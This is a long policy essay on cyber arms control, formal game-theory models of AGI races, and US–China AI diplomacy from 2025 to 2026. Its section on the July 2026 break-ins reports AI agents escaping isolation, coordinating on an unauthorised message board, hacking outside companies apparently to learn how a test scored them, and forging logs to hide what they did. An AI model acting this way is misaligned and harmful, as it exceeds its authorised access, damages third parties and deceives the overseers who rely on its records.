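The UN norms restrict how states use cyber tools, not which tools they have. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) explains why limiting possession would be much harder. Negotiators first need to know roughly how strong each side is. They can count missiles, but a state can copy code without limit, and a tool designed for one target may be useless against another. Technology also changes so fast that an agreement could be out of date before anyone signed it.

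Verification is the greatest obstacle. People can write malicious code almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks. That access would show them weaknesses they could use in an attack of their own. Missile inspectors also learn secrets, but a cyber tool, unlike a missile, often stops working once the other side has seen it, because the target can repair the flaw it depends on.

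During the Cold War, satellites let governments check arms agreements without on-site inspections. The nearest equivalent in cyberspace is to break into the other government's networks and look. That government could not reliably tell this from ordinary spying or preparation for an attack, so an attempt to check an agreement could start the crisis the agreement was meant to prevent.

Governments also have less reason to want a ban than they had with nuclear weapons. Most cyberattacks steal information or interrupt services, and few have killed anyone. They rarely provoke a military response, so they appeal to leaders who want to hurt a rival without starting a war. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. A ban on cyber tools would have removed one of the less violent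 options.

The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* replies that nuclear verification once looked just as hopeless, but became possible when better sensors were combined with new ideas about what to limit. The 1963 test ban supports this. But the tests it banned produced fallout, while a hidden cyber tool produces no comparable evidence until someone uses it.

That leaves limits on use. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports that Helene Pleil and her colleagues, after interviewing experts and reviewing earlier research, suggest defining and punishing harmful uses of cyber tools instead of trying to control the tools. The diplomats who wrote the Geneva Protocol made a similar choice in 1925.

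### An arms race or a general build-up?

In *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, Craig (2020) counted the countries that had a military unit for cyber operations, a national team for responding to computer incidents, or a published cyber security strategy.

| Countries with | 2000 | 2007 | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A military cyber unit | 5 | 17 | 26 | 63 |
| A national incident response team | 12 | 47 | 76 | 129 |
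| A national cyber security strategy | 1 | 7 | 20 | 131 |

Military units spread faster from 2010, and Craig suggests that Stuxnet may be the reason. Some of the increase must have another explanation. South Korea, for example, created its unit in 2010 after 2009 attacks on its banks and government that it blamed on North Korea. Civilian response teams were twice as common as military units in 2017, so many countries had prepared to defend themselves without setting up a military unit.

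Craig then tested what made a country more likely to have a military cyber unit. Countries with more rivals or better programmers were more likely to have one, but whether those rivals had cyber units made no significant difference. The number of attacks a country had suffered mattered in only two of his four statistical models. These results cast doubt on the idea of an arms race and on the idea that shocks drive the build-up. They are also hard to reconcile with Craig and Valeriano's earlier conclusion that the United States and Iran were racing.

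Both findings could still be right. Craig's test records only whether a unit exists, so it misses a country that enlarges its unit after a rival does. A few pairs of states may therefore be racing while most others copy a modern way of organising their armed forces. Researchers would need evidence that states speed up particular programmes in response to particular rivals to show a wider race, and most of that evidence is secret.

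States have used these forces less than many people expected. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20 pairs, most of it minor. Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in 2012, but no cyberattack since then has come close to that. Some of this restraint may be inability, since Craig found that most countries have very little of the necessary skill. Some attacks may also be missing from the count, because researchers can include only those that someone has discovered and made public.

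The build-up does not seem to explain the restraint. Craig found that countries with greater cyber capabilities launched more attacks, and that their capabilities did not deter rivals. They may attack more because they have more opportunities, or because states in conflict build capabilities and use them. Either way, his evidence gives little support to the hope that stronger cyber forces will keep the peace.

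### How to tell whether a rule changed anything

The best available test is a promise Obama and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, made in September 2015 that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. They did not promise to stop spying on each other's governments. If the promise worked, commercial theft should have fallen afterward while other spying continued.

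About a year after the promise, China-US Focus reported that commercial theft had tapered off, according to security companies and officials, but that it was unclear how much of the decline had come before the promise. One of those companies, FireEye, found that break-ins by groups based in China had dropped from dozens a month in 2013 to a handful by the spring of 2016. The decline had begun by the middle of 2014, soon after the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them, which may have stopped officers from stealing for private gain. In 2015 the United States was also threatening sanctions.

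The improvement did not last. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies, and the American and British governments accused China of breaking its promise. By then the United States and China were in a trade war. The promise probably helped for a time, but China also had other reasons to keep it during that period, so it is impossible to say how much the promise itself helped.

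The UN norms are harder to test because they restrict so little of what states do in peacetime. In February 2024 American agencies reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years, apparently so they could disrupt it in a crisis. China denied this. Even if the agencies were right, the hackers had not damaged anything, so they had arguably not broken the norm on critical infrastructure.

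More convincing evidence would be a government that had the access and a reason to attack but held back because of the norm. Repeated cases of governments shutting down hackers on their own territory at a rival's request would also count, particularly if the hackers had been useful to those governments. The first kind of evidence is rare because plans for attacks that never happened usually stay secret. One that did become public was an American plan from 2003, twelve years before the UN norms, to freeze Saddam Hussein's money by attacking Iraqi banks. Officials dropped it because they feared the damage would spread through the world's financial system.

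## Does a disaster change the reasons for racing? What formal models show

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025, revised May 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that if a disaster would hurt both sides equally, its size has no effect on the decision to race. Many people who hope for an AI warning shot expect instead that rivals will be more careful the worse the possible disaster is. They think shared danger will restrain rivals much as it restrained the American officials who considered attacking Iraqi banks.

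### How the disaster cancels out

In Tan's model, two countries are close to being able to deploy AGI. The one that deploys is the leader and the other is the follower. Five quantities determine what each can expect.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The value of the prize if AGI works safely |
| D | The cost to each country of a shared disaster |
| p | The chance that deployment is safe (Tan writes π) |
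| I | What the leader spends to deploy |
| S | The follower's share of the prize |

The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I, and the follower's is SpV − (1 − p)D. The follower spends nothing on deployment but suffers the same disaster with the same probability. Because (1 − p)D appears in both payoffs, it cancels when a country compares the two roles. The advantage of leading is therefore (1 − 2S)pV − I, which does not contain D.

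If the winner takes everything, S is zero, and leading beats following whenever V is greater than I/p, the race threshold. But the leader expects to gain only if V is greater than (I + (1 − p)D)/p, the break-even threshold, which still depends on D.

Suppose that I is 10 and p is 0.5.

| | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Race threshold | 20 | 20 |
| Break-even threshold | 120 | 220 |
| Gap (break-even minus race threshold) | 100 | 200 |

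When the prize is worth between 20 and 120, a country would rather lead than follow, even though it expects to lose by leading. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse. His formal statement of this widening has the sign reversed, because it subtracts the break-even threshold from the race threshold and reports that the difference rises with D, when it falls. The table subtracts the other way round, which gives the result he describes. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar range in a different model, where firms in a large enough market race for AGI although they expect to lose by achieving it.

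Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike survives as long as its enemy doesn't strike either, so waiting has a payoff of zero and the threshold for a first strike rises with D. With the numbers above, the threshold would be 120 and then 220. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a plainer version of his argument, with the conclusion that mutually assured destruction no longer deters anyone in an AGI race.

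### What a warning shot could change

Tan therefore expects a limited disaster alone to do little to slow the race. If the disaster only convinces leaders that ruin would be worse than they had thought, D rises for both countries and the race threshold does not change.

But an incident could also convince leaders that ruin is more likely. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.25 on both sides, the race threshold doubles to 40, and a prize worth 30 would no longer start a race, as it would have before the incident. So even in Tan's model, a warning shot can slow a race, provided it makes leaders think failure is more likely. The pause might be short, because Tan assumes that p rises with time spent on safety research. As confidence returned, the threshold would fall back towards 20. He also expects the value of AGI to grow extremely fast, and a prize worth 50 would start a race at either threshold.

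The result changes again if each country thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. D then no longer cancels out, because each country believes that following would leave everyone's safety to the less careful side. The race threshold becomes (I − D(p<sub>self</sub> − p<sub>rival</sub>))/p<sub>self</sub>. For a country that puts its own chance of safe deployment at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, the threshold is 10 when D is 50 and zero when D is 100. The more such a country fears a disaster, the sooner it will deploy. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and sees it in the leaders of several AI companies, who have said they must compete because others would be less safe.

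It therefore matters a great deal whose system failed. Tan does not work through this case, but the answer follows from his formula. The table covers the case where D is 100 and the country rated both sides at 0.5 before the incident.

| What a country concludes | Its own p | Its rival's p | Its race threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Both sides' systems are less safe | 0.25 | 0.25 | 40 |
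| Only its own systems are less safe | 0.25 | 0.5 | 140 |
| Only its rival's systems are less safe | 0.5 | 0.25 | Below zero |

A country with a threshold below zero would deploy AGI even if it were worth nothing to that country, just to deploy before its rival does. If both countries agreed on whose systems were at fault, one would hold back while the other hurried. It is most dangerous when each blames the other, as American and Chinese officials did over COVID-19, because then both hurry. Each country would find it harder to blame the other's carelessness for a failure in a method they both use.

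Tan accepts that a warning shot would matter if it led governments to change the payoffs. Governments could make developers post a large sum in advance and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would have to be 2D to make a leader as cautious as the two countries together would want, because the disaster would strike both. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, though a smaller sum would still help. Alternatively, rivals could agree to share the prize. With I at 10, p at 0.5 and D at 100, the follower would need about 45 percent of it. Between rival states, either remedy would need an agreement that both trusted, which a race makes hard to reach.

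### If neither side deploys

The cancellation depends on comparing only leading and following. Suppose V is 50 and D is 100, with I and p as before. Leading is then worth 25 − 50 − 10, or −35, and following is worth −50. If both countries wait, each gets zero, which is better than leading or following. The British army's 1903 memorandum on the railway to Seistan also left out the possibility that neither side would build.

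Tan says openly that he is modelling a race already under way, in which a rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". That could be true in the last weeks before deployment, but it is much less obviously true several years earlier, when leaders can still influence what their rivals do.

A worse or more likely disaster makes waiting easier, because a country needs less trust in its rival to wait. Suppose a country can deploy first if it acts now and puts the chance of its rival deploying later at q. Waiting is then worth −50q and deploying is worth −35, so waiting is better as long as q is below 70 percent. If D is 200, the limit rises to 85 percent. If D stays at 100 but an incident cuts p to 0.25 for both sides, the limit rises to about 97 percent.

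Tan's suicide region is therefore also the range in which trust could prevent deployment. Inside it, a country deploys only because it expects its rival to. Above the break-even threshold, a country expects to gain by deploying even if its rival would have waited, so trusting its rival would not stop it. A wider region means more situations in which mutual waiting could be stable. But an incident can also destroy trust. If it raised q from 60 to 90 percent and changed nothing else, a country that had been waiting would deploy.

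### When the rival's choice is open

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), treats the rival's behaviour as a choice and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, each loses an amount, c, because of the added danger. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x.

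A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected reward and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20. The table shows what happens when c is smaller or larger than the gain.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Own payoff if c = 10 | Own payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | Normal | 70 | 50 |
| Normal | Fast | 30 | 10 |
| Fast | Fast | 50 | 30 |

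When c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if they both kept to the normal pace. When c is 30, neither country gains by speeding up if both are going at the normal pace, so cooperation is stable once they reach it. c only has to exceed 20 for this to hold, rather than the whole first-mover advantage of 80, because going faster improves a country's odds without guaranteeing that it wins.

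Tan's cancellation also appears in this table, where going fast against a fast rival is better by 20 whether c is 10 or 30. In both models, racing is the better response to a rival that is certain to race, but the models differ on whether every rival is certain to race. They also give different forecasts for a warning shot. In the RAND model, a warning shot that raised c from 10 to 30 would make restraint possible but would not bring it about. Two countries that were already racing would still have to slow down together, since either would lose by slowing alone.

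Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works best when AGI is probably still many rounds away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, which suggests that an early incident would encourage restraint more than a late one. The threat also requires that each country can see what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues add that minor accidents could cause a public backlash against a country that had accelerated, which would reduce the advantage of going fast.

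RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a game in which both sides end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of AGI-produced "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model also includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

### Whether one side's restraint makes anyone safer

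In Tan's model, a country that holds back does not reduce the danger, because its rival deploys an equally risky system. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. It assumes that the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what is safe, so a leader that slows down does reduce the risk at once, at least until its rival catches up.

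They find that the firms race if the danger is low. If it is moderate, racing and mutual slowing can both be stable. If it is high enough, it no longer makes sense for both firms to race at every stage, because the leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did. In one of their examples from the moderate range, a leader that slowed alone until its rival caught up would earn only about 1.5 percent less than by racing throughout. With a difference that small, a shock that made the danger look somewhat greater could be enough to make the leader slow. They model profit-seeking firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

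*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses to maximise safety avoids the risk and may still win later. Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By their formulas, a mutual pause then becomes stable once losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. At about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. Between those figures, the outcome depends on how much the states trust each other.

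The results of these models differ from Tan's largely because a careful developer in them can lower the risk. That is plausible for a country with a clear lead, since nobody else can yet build the most dangerous systems. It is much less plausible for a country that is level with its rival, because stopping may only change which of them causes the disaster.

### Trust and hostility

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models trust between two firms. Stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. With low trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster, and either outcome is stable. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

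Seeing more of what a rival does can make a firm less likely to stop. At moderate levels of trust, a firm that will quickly learn when its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. If both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy has a simpler effect. The longer a firm can hide its most advanced models, the larger the lead it can build before anyone responds, and the harder it is to keep both firms at a slower pace.

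A country may also race because it would hate to see its rival win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models how such hostility affects risk. In each period, two states can deploy what they have or wait and learn more, and they can choose between a more powerful version and a safer one. In the model, greater hostility either raises the risk of a shared disaster or leaves it unchanged. An incident that made two governments more hostile to each other could therefore make a race more dangerous, even if it also frightened them.

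The risk also depends on the size of the gap between competitors. Stafford and colleagues compare them to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those who are level have a fair chance without cheating, but a runner slightly behind may cut corners. So if a leader paused after an accident and its rival drew level, the risk might fall between bitter enemies, because the rival would no longer need to gamble. It would probably rise between moderate rivals, because a state that had been too far behind to take risks would now have a reason to.

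Even a technical fix can increase the total risk. If engineers learn from an accident how to make a powerful system somewhat safer, a state that had avoided the system as too dangerous may decide to use it. Beyond a certain point, however, further safety improvements do reduce the total risk.

### What leaders would believe afterwards

The outcome in these models depends on what leaders believe about p, D and each other, but the models mostly take those beliefs as given, and none shows how leaders would form them after an incident. Roussel and colleagues say that states act on the perceived cost of losing control, but treat that cost as fixed and leave differences of belief to later work. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge the risks alike. Tan allows for rivals who disagree about whose systems are safer, but does not explain how an accident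 would produce that disagreement.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) comes closest. It models a laboratory that publishes proof of a dangerous capability. The warning makes rushing look riskier to a rival laboratory, but it also suggests that the sender is ahead, because advanced projects are more likely to turn up dangerous findings. In the paper's numerical example, the rival expects to lose 1.4 by accelerating before the warning and to gain 1 after it. The confirmed hazard adds to the expected loss from rushing, but the rival's estimate of the chance that the sender has reached an important milestone also rises, from 22 to 70 percent. This example assumes the rival ignores that advanced laboratories have more reason to keep quiet. When the rival takes that into account, it accelerates after some warnings and not others.

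An AI accident could likewise alarm a rival government the way Chernobyl did and impress it the way Sputnik did. But Ding studies voluntary warnings between companies, and assumes that everyone accepts the evidence and that the rival updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Rival governments do not always respond to evidence that way, as the Soviet reaction to Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons showed.

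## What governments did after the AI shocks of 2025 and 2026

The United States and China have now faced both kinds of shock. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that many Americans treated as a rival's success. In July 2026 the American company OpenAI lost control of hundreds of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and they broke into another company's computers.

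### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It did about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and the price of the chips. On 27 January Nvidia, whose chips train most advanced AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

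Much of what looks like the American response had begun before the market fell on 27 January. On 21 January OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. On 23 January Trump ordered his officials to write the AI Action Plan, which they published in July. Microsoft and Meta had also already announced large spending increases. Controls on selling advanced chips to China dated from October 2022, and President Biden had issued a rule limiting sales to much of the world a week before R1 came out.

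The new measures were smaller. Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred officials from using DeepSeek on government devices. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Biden's officials had also considered this step, but R1 strengthened the case for it. Trump let the sales resume about three months later, and in December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. A government that believed it was in a desperate race would hardly have allowed that.

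In China, R1 mostly increased confidence in existing policy. Xi invited DeepSeek's founder to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025, and in August the government published a plan to spread AI through the economy, an aim it had announced in March 2024. In both countries, R1 changed public discussion of the competition more than government policy.

### The break-ins of 2026

The July break-in began with a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test would score them. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September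 AI safety dialogue*, reports that the agents forged logs to hide their activity, and that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that spring. OpenAI and outside researchers did not describe the scale of the attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", until late August.

Other developers reported similar incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models entered real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, and found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model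 from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies* (2026).

The reported harm was unauthorised entry into private computer systems, far short of a catastrophe. The developers confirmed that their own models were responsible, so Washington and Beijing had no dispute over the cause like the one over the origin of COVID-19.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

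The United States and China had first held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The meeting produced no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in 2025.

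U.S.-China talks on AI revived well before the July break-in because of Mythos, a model Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026, whose capabilities for cyberattacks worried both governments. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report from the week of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, describes quiet discussions about an emergency channel, which officials attributed to shared alarm over Mythos. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

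Trump sounded doubtful even then. He told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to talk of guardrails "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would lead for the United States, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

The table sets the later steps beside the competitive measures of the same months.

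| 2026 | Talks | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi agree to start a dialogue on AI | The United States has recently accused groups mainly in China of copying American models |
| July | News organisations report talks planned for September | Washington considers limits on American companies' use of Chinese models |
| September | The two governments agree on an incident channel | American security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying models |
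| November | Trump and Xi discuss human control of AI in Shenzhen | A new American rule restricts Chinese use of advanced chips in other countries |

The May agreement came two months before the break-in, so the break-in cannot have caused it. The September talks also followed from that agreement. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) traced the planned talks to the May summit.

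Even the format of the talks was uncertain. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early September a White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for the middle of the month. The two sides eventually discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026). This put AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs and made it easier for either government to tie progress on safety to its other demands. Beijing reportedly wanted to reopen the question of chip controls.

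### What the break-in added

In May Bessent had talked about who might get hold of a powerful model, but by September, according to Chen's sources, the United States wanted to cooperate with China on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had suggested, they said, that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Around the time the scale of the break-in became known, China's internet regulator warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks".

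The timing suggests that the break-in mattered, but "AI-directed cyberattacks" could also mean attacks by people using AI. The US government was worried that China would soon have a model as capable as Mythos, which would have been reason enough to raise the subject. The idea of an emergency channel also predated the break-in. The break-in probably added a concern about what models might do by themselves.

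The most closely related proposal did not appear in the published results. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists only a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. It also mentions a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. The two governments' wording is nearly identical, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows, except that the American text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

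### What the incident channel leaves undefined

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is unclear what would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

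The July break-in shows why these details matter. It involved an American developer and no reported Chinese victim, so American officials could reasonably have decided that it was none of China's business, even though a similar group of agents could have attacked a Chinese company just as easily. Governments can also pass on only what they know. If a developer needs weeks to work out what its agents did, a fast line between capitals is of little use until somebody requires the developer to report sooner. The 1963 hotline had no list of incidents either, but a president who was about to send aircraft towards Soviet warships knew that Moscow would need an explanation.

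The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that a rival could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. Its deputy director, Xiao (2026), argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition. A message saying "those agents are ours, and we are trying to stop them" could prevent such a mistake even if neither side trusted the other very much, though the receiving government would still have to decide whether to believe it.

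### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would go further than a communication channel, since it could help each government judge the other's precautions.

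Trump and Xi met nine days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi calling for coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention the dialogue or the channel. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

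Bessent made the most ambitious claim afterwards, saying that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account does not include it, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent's wording would be satisfied even if a human approved a list of targets in a few seconds. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

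### Distillation, chips and military AI

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The technique is common, but American companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing this in January 2025. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) records that, shortly before the May 2026 summit, a White House memorandum accused foreign groups, mainly based in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. A White House adviser later accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using Anthropic's model Fable to help build its K3. On 8 September, less than three weeks before the two governments agreed on the incident channel, American security agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six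 Chinese AI firms* (2026).

In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The dispute affects safety because an American company may fear that sharing details of a dangerous capability will help a competitor reproduce it.

By May the United States had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. But American rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials fear tampering. Nvidia had delivered none when Fudan University published its analysis later that month. In November Bessent said Chinese orders were still scarce because China was trying to build its own chips. American controls and Chinese caution were both pushing China towards self-sufficiency,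 and Chinese-made chips already accounted for more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments in the country in 2025.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil would need American licences for advanced chips, and Chinese developers would find it harder to rent computing power in overseas data centres. Bessent's department helped write the rule. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) links it to reports of smuggling and to a scandal that had just forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The break-in does not appear to have been a cause.

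Military plans also predate the break-in. In January 2026 the US Department of War adopted an AI strategy to put new commercial models into military use within 30 days of release. The department considers moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not reliably do what their users intend. China's armed forces had been planning for what they call "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019.

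### How Chinese commentators explain American motives

Chinese state media and commentators mostly rejected the idea that fear of AI had led Washington to negotiate. Asia Times (2026) reports their view that the United States wanted talks because it was losing ground to Chinese models. In July the Global Times, a state newspaper, wrote that Washington had given up hope of eliminating China as a competitor and was trying to keep its lead for as long as possible. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, called the talks a tactic for the American midterm elections and predicted "toothless" clauses. He said the policy of containing China would become more obvious after the vote.

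The new chip rule came about two weeks after the election, and the channel has no published duties, so he was right about much. But elections do not explain why Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals, and Reuters gives other reasons for the rule's timing.

Fudan University's more measured analysis notes Bessent's claim that the United States could discuss AI because it was ahead, and his hope of spreading "U.S. values" through the rules. It adds that a protocol aimed at terrorists and criminals restricts neither government. Chinese leaders who see the talks this way could still want a communication channel, but they would have little reason to accept limits that preserved an American lead. According to Chen, a blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted in late August that any limits on advanced AI must apply equally to both countries' models.

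China was pressing for regulation against American resistance, but it also signed the American-backed Carolina Principles, which discourage new rules written specifically for AI. It signed around the beginning of September, just after the scale of the break-in became known.

### Responses at home

The strictest reported American action against particular models came before the public knew much about the July break-in. The Washington Examiner reported on 21 July that the Trump administration had recently pressed Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. In June Trump also set up voluntary security reviews of advanced models before their release, but his officials had not published the criteria by early September.

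Congress has moved more slowly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026) describes three major proposals that would let the federal government evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. None has become law. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the hacking incidents. According to Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), OpenAI had reportedly admitted to 80 cases of losing control of its models. A court could make such failures expensive for one company without any agreement with China.

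Some developers have proposed limits of their own. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders suggested a series of capability limits, measured by how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It will be much harder for rival governments to verify a limit if two American companies cannot agree on what to measure.

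### Fright, rivalry and preparation

Mythos is the best evidence for the view that shared fear produces restraint. After it, the American and Chinese governments kept competing, but they also restarted talks that Washington had let lapse. The pattern of Sputnik would have suggested that this American success would make China hurry and the United States more confident. Unlike a satellite, though, Mythos showed that similar models could threaten computers in any country, including the one that built it first. The modest result so far is an incident channel, which is a form of notification, the weakest kind of restraint. There are no rules yet on what the two sides must report through it.

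The competitive measures only partly support the view that rivalry dominates. If the break-in had set off a race, at least one government should have sped up a programme because of it, and there is no good evidence that any did. The distillation dispute, the chip controls and the military strategy all began earlier or had other causes. Rivalry seems instead to have limited how much restraint the shock could produce. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, treating a shared danger as a reason to stay ahead.

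Earlier preparation explains the channel between American and Chinese officials better than alarm over the July break-in does. Officials had discussed the idea since May, and the leaders already had a September summit planned where they could announce it. They might well have agreed to it even without the break-in. The agreement is so limited partly because, when they announced it, the two sides had no agreed guidelines for AI like those the IAEA had ready before Chernobyl.

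## What a larger AI incident would have to show for rivals to cooperate

The July 2026 break-in did limited harm, and OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. A larger incident could kill people in several countries while its cause was still in doubt. How the United States and China responded would then depend heavily on what the incident seemed to show about the technology and about each other.

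### How AI incidents differ from earlier shocks

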